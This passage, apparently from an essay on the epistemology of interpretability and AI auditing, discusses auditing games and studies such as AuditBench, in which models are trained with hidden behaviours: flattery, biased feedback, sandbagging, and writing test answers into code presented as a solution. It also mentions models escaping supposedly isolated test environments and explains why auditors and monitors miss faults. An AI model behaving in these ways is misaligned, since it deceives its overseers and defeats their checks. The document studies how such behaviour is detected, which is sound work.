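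The people who make a graph and the people who read it may learn very different things from it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes an analyst, who interprets evidence about a model and selects an account of it, from a recipient, who interprets that account. Zhong rightly calls what the recipient understands "an empirical question", since making information about a model visible doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. The researchers who made the graph of 36 + 59 had to choose which features to group and which arrows to leave out. A developer who reads the published diagram sees a few labeled boxes but not the groupings that the researchers tried and rejected, which would help her judge how far to trust a label.

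Some of what developers know may be skill they haven't written down. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart holds that one kind of understanding consists in skills, which a person learns by practice and can use deliberately. For example, a radiologist has a skill for looking for tumours in X-rays that a visitor with equally good eyesight lacks. Stuart cites a four-year study in which Poliseli found that ecologists often developed their skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit.

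Interpretability research plausibly works the same way. Deciding that two features are similar enough to group together, or that a label is suspiciously neat, seems to take the kind of judgment a radiologist uses. But this claim rests on an analogy with ecology and medicine, not on a study of interpretability researchers. A study could test it by giving experienced researchers and newcomers the same instructions and asking each person to group the same features independently. If the experienced researchers agreed with each other and the newcomers didn't, the experienced ones would have learned something that the instructions left out.

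Such a result would support the ability claim, but a reductionist could still reply that the instructions were incomplete. Poliseli's ecologists seem to have put at least some of their methods into words later. Even so, the difference would be real for a developer who has only the current instructions.

### Whether usefulness is the right test

Developers usually want to find out why a model fails and fix it, not just predict what it will do, so one could test explanations by whether they help people find and fix failures. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed judging explanations by how well they serve people's purposes, and Colin and colleagues follow them. Their results support this approach, since the standard measure of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help people. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, ratings didn't predict which explanations would help either. Some evidence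 also links usefulness to understanding. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and colleagues in which people debugged a system better when their mental model of it was closer to how it behaved.

People who can simulate a model more easily don't necessarily make better decisions with it. Kaur and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to simulate a model with few inputs, but were no more or less willing to follow its predictions. Showing people too much of a model's workings could also make them follow it when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

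The more serious objection is that a repair can work without anyone understanding why. Suppose a developer sees from a map that her classifier relies on snow. She replaces the backgrounds in the training pictures with plain grey, retrains the classifier, and finds that it now gets huskies in snow right. She concludes that it relies on the animals' faces, but it actually relies on collars, which only the huskies wear. The map was useful and the repair succeeded, but she is wrong about why it worked. She might also have tried grey backgrounds without the map, as a standard remedy. A comparison group without maps would show how often developers do that, but it wouldn't show what either group believed afterwards.

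*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and may feel that they understand the speaker once they have pressed it.

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish "enabledness", knowing how to do something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is so. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles, subtracting one bottle for each verse. A beginner with shallow enabledness can change the 99 to 77. Somebody with deep comprehension notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". If they were only asked to change the starting number, the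 beginner would look just as competent as the person with deep comprehension. Buschmeier and colleagues think the two kinds of understanding usually depend on each other, and that complex actions regularly require some comprehension.

A defender of usefulness can answer that a developer who reliably repairs models has all the understanding she needs. Stuart would count her skill as understanding in its own right if she had learned it and could use it deliberately. This answer is fair if she has the skill. But Stuart also holds that a skill is better developed the more robust it is to changes in the environment, and one successful repair is little evidence of such robustness. The objection therefore applies to tests that stop after one repair, not to usefulness in general.

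A better test would give the developer more faults to repair, including some that the usual remedies don't fix. Auditors face a similar task in auditing games, where teams search a model for a planted problem. It would also help to ask the developer to predict the result of each new trial. If the developer with the grey backgrounds understands her classifier, she should be able to say how it will classify a husky without its collar.

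## What auditors learn from explanations of a model's internals

The developer with the grey backgrounds knew that her classifier got huskies in snow wrong, but an auditor often has to find out whether a model has a fault at all. Researchers study this task with auditing games, in which people search for a planted fault without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams audited a model with a hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high marks in ways the model's designers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. So people can sometimes discover a hidden objective without knowing in advance what to look for. But we can't tell from this count alone how much explanations of the model's internals helped, or why one team failed. To measure how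 much they helped, researchers would need many teams that differed only in whether they had the explanations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a single team had to find out which of only ten specially trained models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The team couldn't identify them from inputs and outputs alone. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that success under those conditions isn't strong evidence that the method would have helped the team. A feature labelled "deliberate mistakes" is much easier to pick out of a long list if you know it should be there.

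### An AI investigator in place of a human team

A human team can't play the same game again once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, which can start afresh any number of times. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, with four differently trained versions for every behaviour. Some flatter every user. Some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everybody else normally. Others, when given a programming problem that has no solution, write a program that contains the answers to the tests and present it as a complete solution. The models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked about it.

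The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged the investigation a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. The table gives the overall success rate for some conditions.

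| What the investigator had besides chat | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The model's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0 |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2 |
| Many answers whose first words were fixed in advance | 51.6 |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Answers from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

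The scoring is generous, because an investigator that always included flattery among its ten guesses would get credit for identifying every flattering model without investigating anything. This matters less when comparing tools, because the investigator had ten guesses in every condition.

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Five other tools read or changed its activations, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the version easiest to audit, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. On another version they made almost no difference, and on the remaining two they lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in English, were among the best of the five. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any version.

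Features helped a great deal in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about regulating AI whenever a user discusses a specific law. The investigator identified this behaviour in one such model in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a list of features. The labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. If features made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose this case from a large set of results to illustrate their point, and the model was one of the twelve on which they had developed their tools. Access to internals also wasn't essential, since activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs and two tools that used only the model's outputs did so in 15.

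The result was different for a model that cheats on programming tests. One of its features had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the hidden behaviour. The investigator still missed the behaviour. It asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was writing the test answers into its programs.

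In both cases the features indicated a topic. For the model biased against regulation, the topic was nearly enough to find the behaviour, since anyone who asks about AI laws will see it. Someone who knows only that the other model has a feature for programming contests still has to think of a way to cheat in them.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator can have good evidence and still miss the hidden behaviour. Each corresponds to something a reader has to bring to an explanation.

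Investigators often leave a good tool unused or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could ask the model to continue a piece of raw text, it never did. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The same techniques worked much better when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and handed over all the results. The investigator lacked skill here, like the visitor who has good eyesight but doesn't know how to look for a tumour in an X-ray.

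Evidence can also distract an auditor. In some runs, the investigator received summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program that tests a model by inventing situations for it. With the summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries helped it find models that defer to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found models with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 without the summaries. The summaries describe what a model did, not its internals, but a long list of features presents the same difficulty. Like the people looking at the poison ivy, the investigator had to judge which details mattered, and it gave too much weight to those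 it was shown.

Finally, checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The investigator mistook this for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Like the baseball visitor who pictured four round objects, it already had a concept that seemed to fit, so it had no reason to look for another.

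The investigator presumably knew that a program can contain the answers to its own tests, since this is a familiar trick. In terms of Malfatti's model, the investigator accepted this fact but didn't relate it to the feature's label. A reductionist can correctly say that the investigator lacked the proposition that this feature was a sign of that kind of cheating. A report that included this proposition would probably have solved the problem. But the label didn't include it, and the people who label features can't know in advance which connection an investigation will need.

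### Other readers

All these results come from one small language model, and human auditors may do better or worse. A person who has marked programming homework might have thought of the cheating at once. But most of the data scientists who saw the spike at age 38 didn't find it suspicious. The researchers who ran the sandbagging game wrote in 2025 that AI investigators still had severe limitations and that people were better at detecting such faults. AI models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

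However, a more capable reader doesn't automatically gain more from an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had much stronger models read explanations and asked them about behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names and ignored the arithmetic.

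Readers saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. This is a counterfactual simulation test. Unlike the tests of attribution graphs, it had a baseline, in which readers saw only the conversation and the edit. Other readers could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. Some of the researchers had helped to develop two of the tools, so bias against the tools seems unlikely.

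The explanations nearly always mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's output included such a statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. The reader was like the father in Grimm's example, who hasn't connected his son's hives with the peanuts. An auditor who wants to understand why a model did something needs that connection most of all.

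This result has limits too. Much of what the explanations contained was already obvious from the conversation, so they could add little. The readers also couldn't intervene on the model's activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did to test the arrows in their graphs. And the same kinds of tools have helped investigators find planted behaviours, perhaps because a planted behaviour often involves an unusual topic, which a label can name.

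Background information also affects AI auditors, sometimes more than evidence about the model does. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), auditors using Petri tested whether coding models would resort to unintended workarounds when a task was impossible. A panel of other models scored this behaviour from 1 to 10. When the auditors could read records of how the same model had behaved on a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But the auditors had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and most of the rise occurred even when they received only the abstract. A few sentences about the kind of behaviour they were looking for apparently helped them more than the records did, much as knowing that the topic is "washing clothes" helps people follow Bransford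 and Johnson's passage.

Other background had the opposite effect. When auditors received a real program to base their tests on, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Neither kind of background had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours Slater and colleagues studied, and the records made no difference when they described the task in another way. An audit that reports a score of 1.7 may be accurate about what happened in its tests, but a reader who doesn't know how the auditors prepared could easily take the score as a fact about the model alone.

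### From the investigator to the board

Most people who act on an audit took no part in it and learn about the model from a report or a summary of one. Suppose a human investigator finds that a model cheats on programming tests, but only when a problem has no solution. The table shows what different readers might be told in this invented case, and what each could say about a very hard but solvable problem.

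| Reader | What she has | What she can say about a hard but solvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator | All the trials, the guesses that failed and the feature labels | The model will probably not cheat, and she knows how to check |
| A reader of the full report | "The model cheated on 30 of 40 unsolvable problems and none of 40 solvable ones" | The model will probably not cheat |
| A reader of the summary | "The model sometimes cheats on programming tests" | It might cheat |
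| A member of the board | "The auditors found one problem, and the developer has corrected it" | Nothing |

Every sentence in the second column is true, and if the auditors are trustworthy, each reader gains knowledge from it. On Grimm's view, the person who reads the full report also gains some understanding, because she learns what the cheating depends on. The summary needed only the extra words "when the problem has no solution" to include this. The board could therefore have learned it second-hand, but whoever wrote the summary left out the part that answers what-if questions.

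The investigator's skill is harder to pass on. She can describe the tests she ran and list the guesses that turned out wrong, but another auditor who reads the list won't necessarily know what to try on a different model. If the evidence included a feature labelled "competitive programming", the report might repeat the label. A director who has never written a program would learn very little from the label, but might feel that she had learned a lot.

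A report that the auditors found nothing is the easiest to misread. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault and auditors never report a fault that isn't there. If they find 58 per cent of faults, as the investigator did with the best tool in AuditBench, a report of "no fault found" lowers the chance that the model has one from 50 per cent to about 30. On the version of the models that was hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, which would lower the chance only to about 44 per cent. A director can't tell from the wording how much the report lowers the chance of a fault. That depends on the auditors' success rate on similar models, which often nobody has measured.

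### What current rules ask for

Illinois has enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), whose audit rules apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own plan, so the audit examines the company more than the model.

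The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". The lead auditor, who signs the report, need not have this expertise. The report must cover the company's compliance, any material deviations and the reasons for them, its internal controls, and the methods and information the auditors used. An auditor could meet all these requirements without being able to predict anything about the model. In practice, an auditor will need to know a fair amount about such models to judge whether a company assessed its model's dangers properly, but the Act contains no test of this knowledge.

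It does guarantee the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. In return, the company may forbid her to copy or remove documents or take notes, and may require her to read the documents on its premises. An auditor without notes has to rely on memory, and if the compression accounts are right, she will remember more of what she has understood than of what she hasn't. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Details of how a model works internally seem especially likely to be redacted on one of these grounds.

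European rules give evaluators much closer access to the model. Under the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page), the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, including the model's weights and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while somebody is using it. With that access, an expert could test an explanation by intervening on the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

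So the European rules give experts the means to understand a model, but the experts can meet the legal requirements by delivering an assessment, even if they don't understand the model. Before asking for access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its tests and safeguards. This could help more than another document would, because officials can ask about whatever they haven't understood. The regulation makes one explicit demand for clarity, which is that any reply from the company to the Commission's preliminary findings must be "clear, well-structured and intelligible".

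In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily committed to four layers of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes these as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee receives reports and ensures that the company deals with any problems. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method.

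The committee will find it hard to ensure that a company has dealt with a problem if nobody can tell it why the repair worked, even though on paper it needs only conclusions. For example, the developer with the grey backgrounds would have honestly reported that she had corrected her classifier, even though it still relied on collars.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points to new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could include the kind of examination Scriven had in mind, in which auditors study an unfamiliar model and predict what it will do.

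### Whether reliable knowledge is enough

Rules that ask only for evidence and conclusions are defensible. The passengers at Paddington needed to know which stairs led to the replacement bus, but they didn't need to understand how trains work. A regulator deciding whether a company may keep offering a model may likewise need only a true answer from a reliable source. Reliability is also easier to check than understanding. Researchers can plant faults in a hundred models and count how many an auditor finds.

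An auditor with access to a model doesn't have to predict what it will do, because she can run it and see. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own test. Someone who wants to know what Gemma will do when the names in a program change can change them and run Gemma again. If understanding is valuable because it allows predictions, an auditor with enough time and computing power might manage without it.

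However, auditors who run a model can answer only the questions that someone has thought to ask. The lamp with twenty causes had more than a million cases, and a language model has far more possible inputs. Someone had to suspect that the names "max" and "min" mattered before renaming them. Business Standard recounts that the accord followed incidents in which models under test got out of supposedly isolated environments and reached outside systems. An auditor who worked through a fixed list of dangerous requests and reliably recorded which ones a model refused wouldn't have learned anything about this danger.

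A tool's reliability also depends on the models being audited. The best tool in AuditBench led to success in 86.6 per cent of runs on one version of the models. On the hardest version, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which version best resembles future models. An auditor who relies on a tool's record therefore has to judge whether the new model is enough like the old ones, which she can't determine from the record. She will judge better if she knows why the tool works on some models and fails on others.

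A reductionist can accept all of this and say that the auditor needs more knowledge, about the tool as well as the model. That is right for any limit researchers have already found, and they should put it in the report. But a report can't list limits that nobody has found yet. As the insufficiency claim implies, someone still has to work out how the report's contents bear on a case its writers didn't foresee.

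The person who chooses an audit's tests has to understand the model, at least to some degree, and so does whoever decides whether old findings still apply, but not everyone who uses the audit does. Illinois requires an audit once a year, and a company may change its model many times in between. A regulator who reads last year's report needs to notice that the auditors tested a different model, even if she can't predict what the changed model will do. She can't notice this from a summary that leaves out what they tested.
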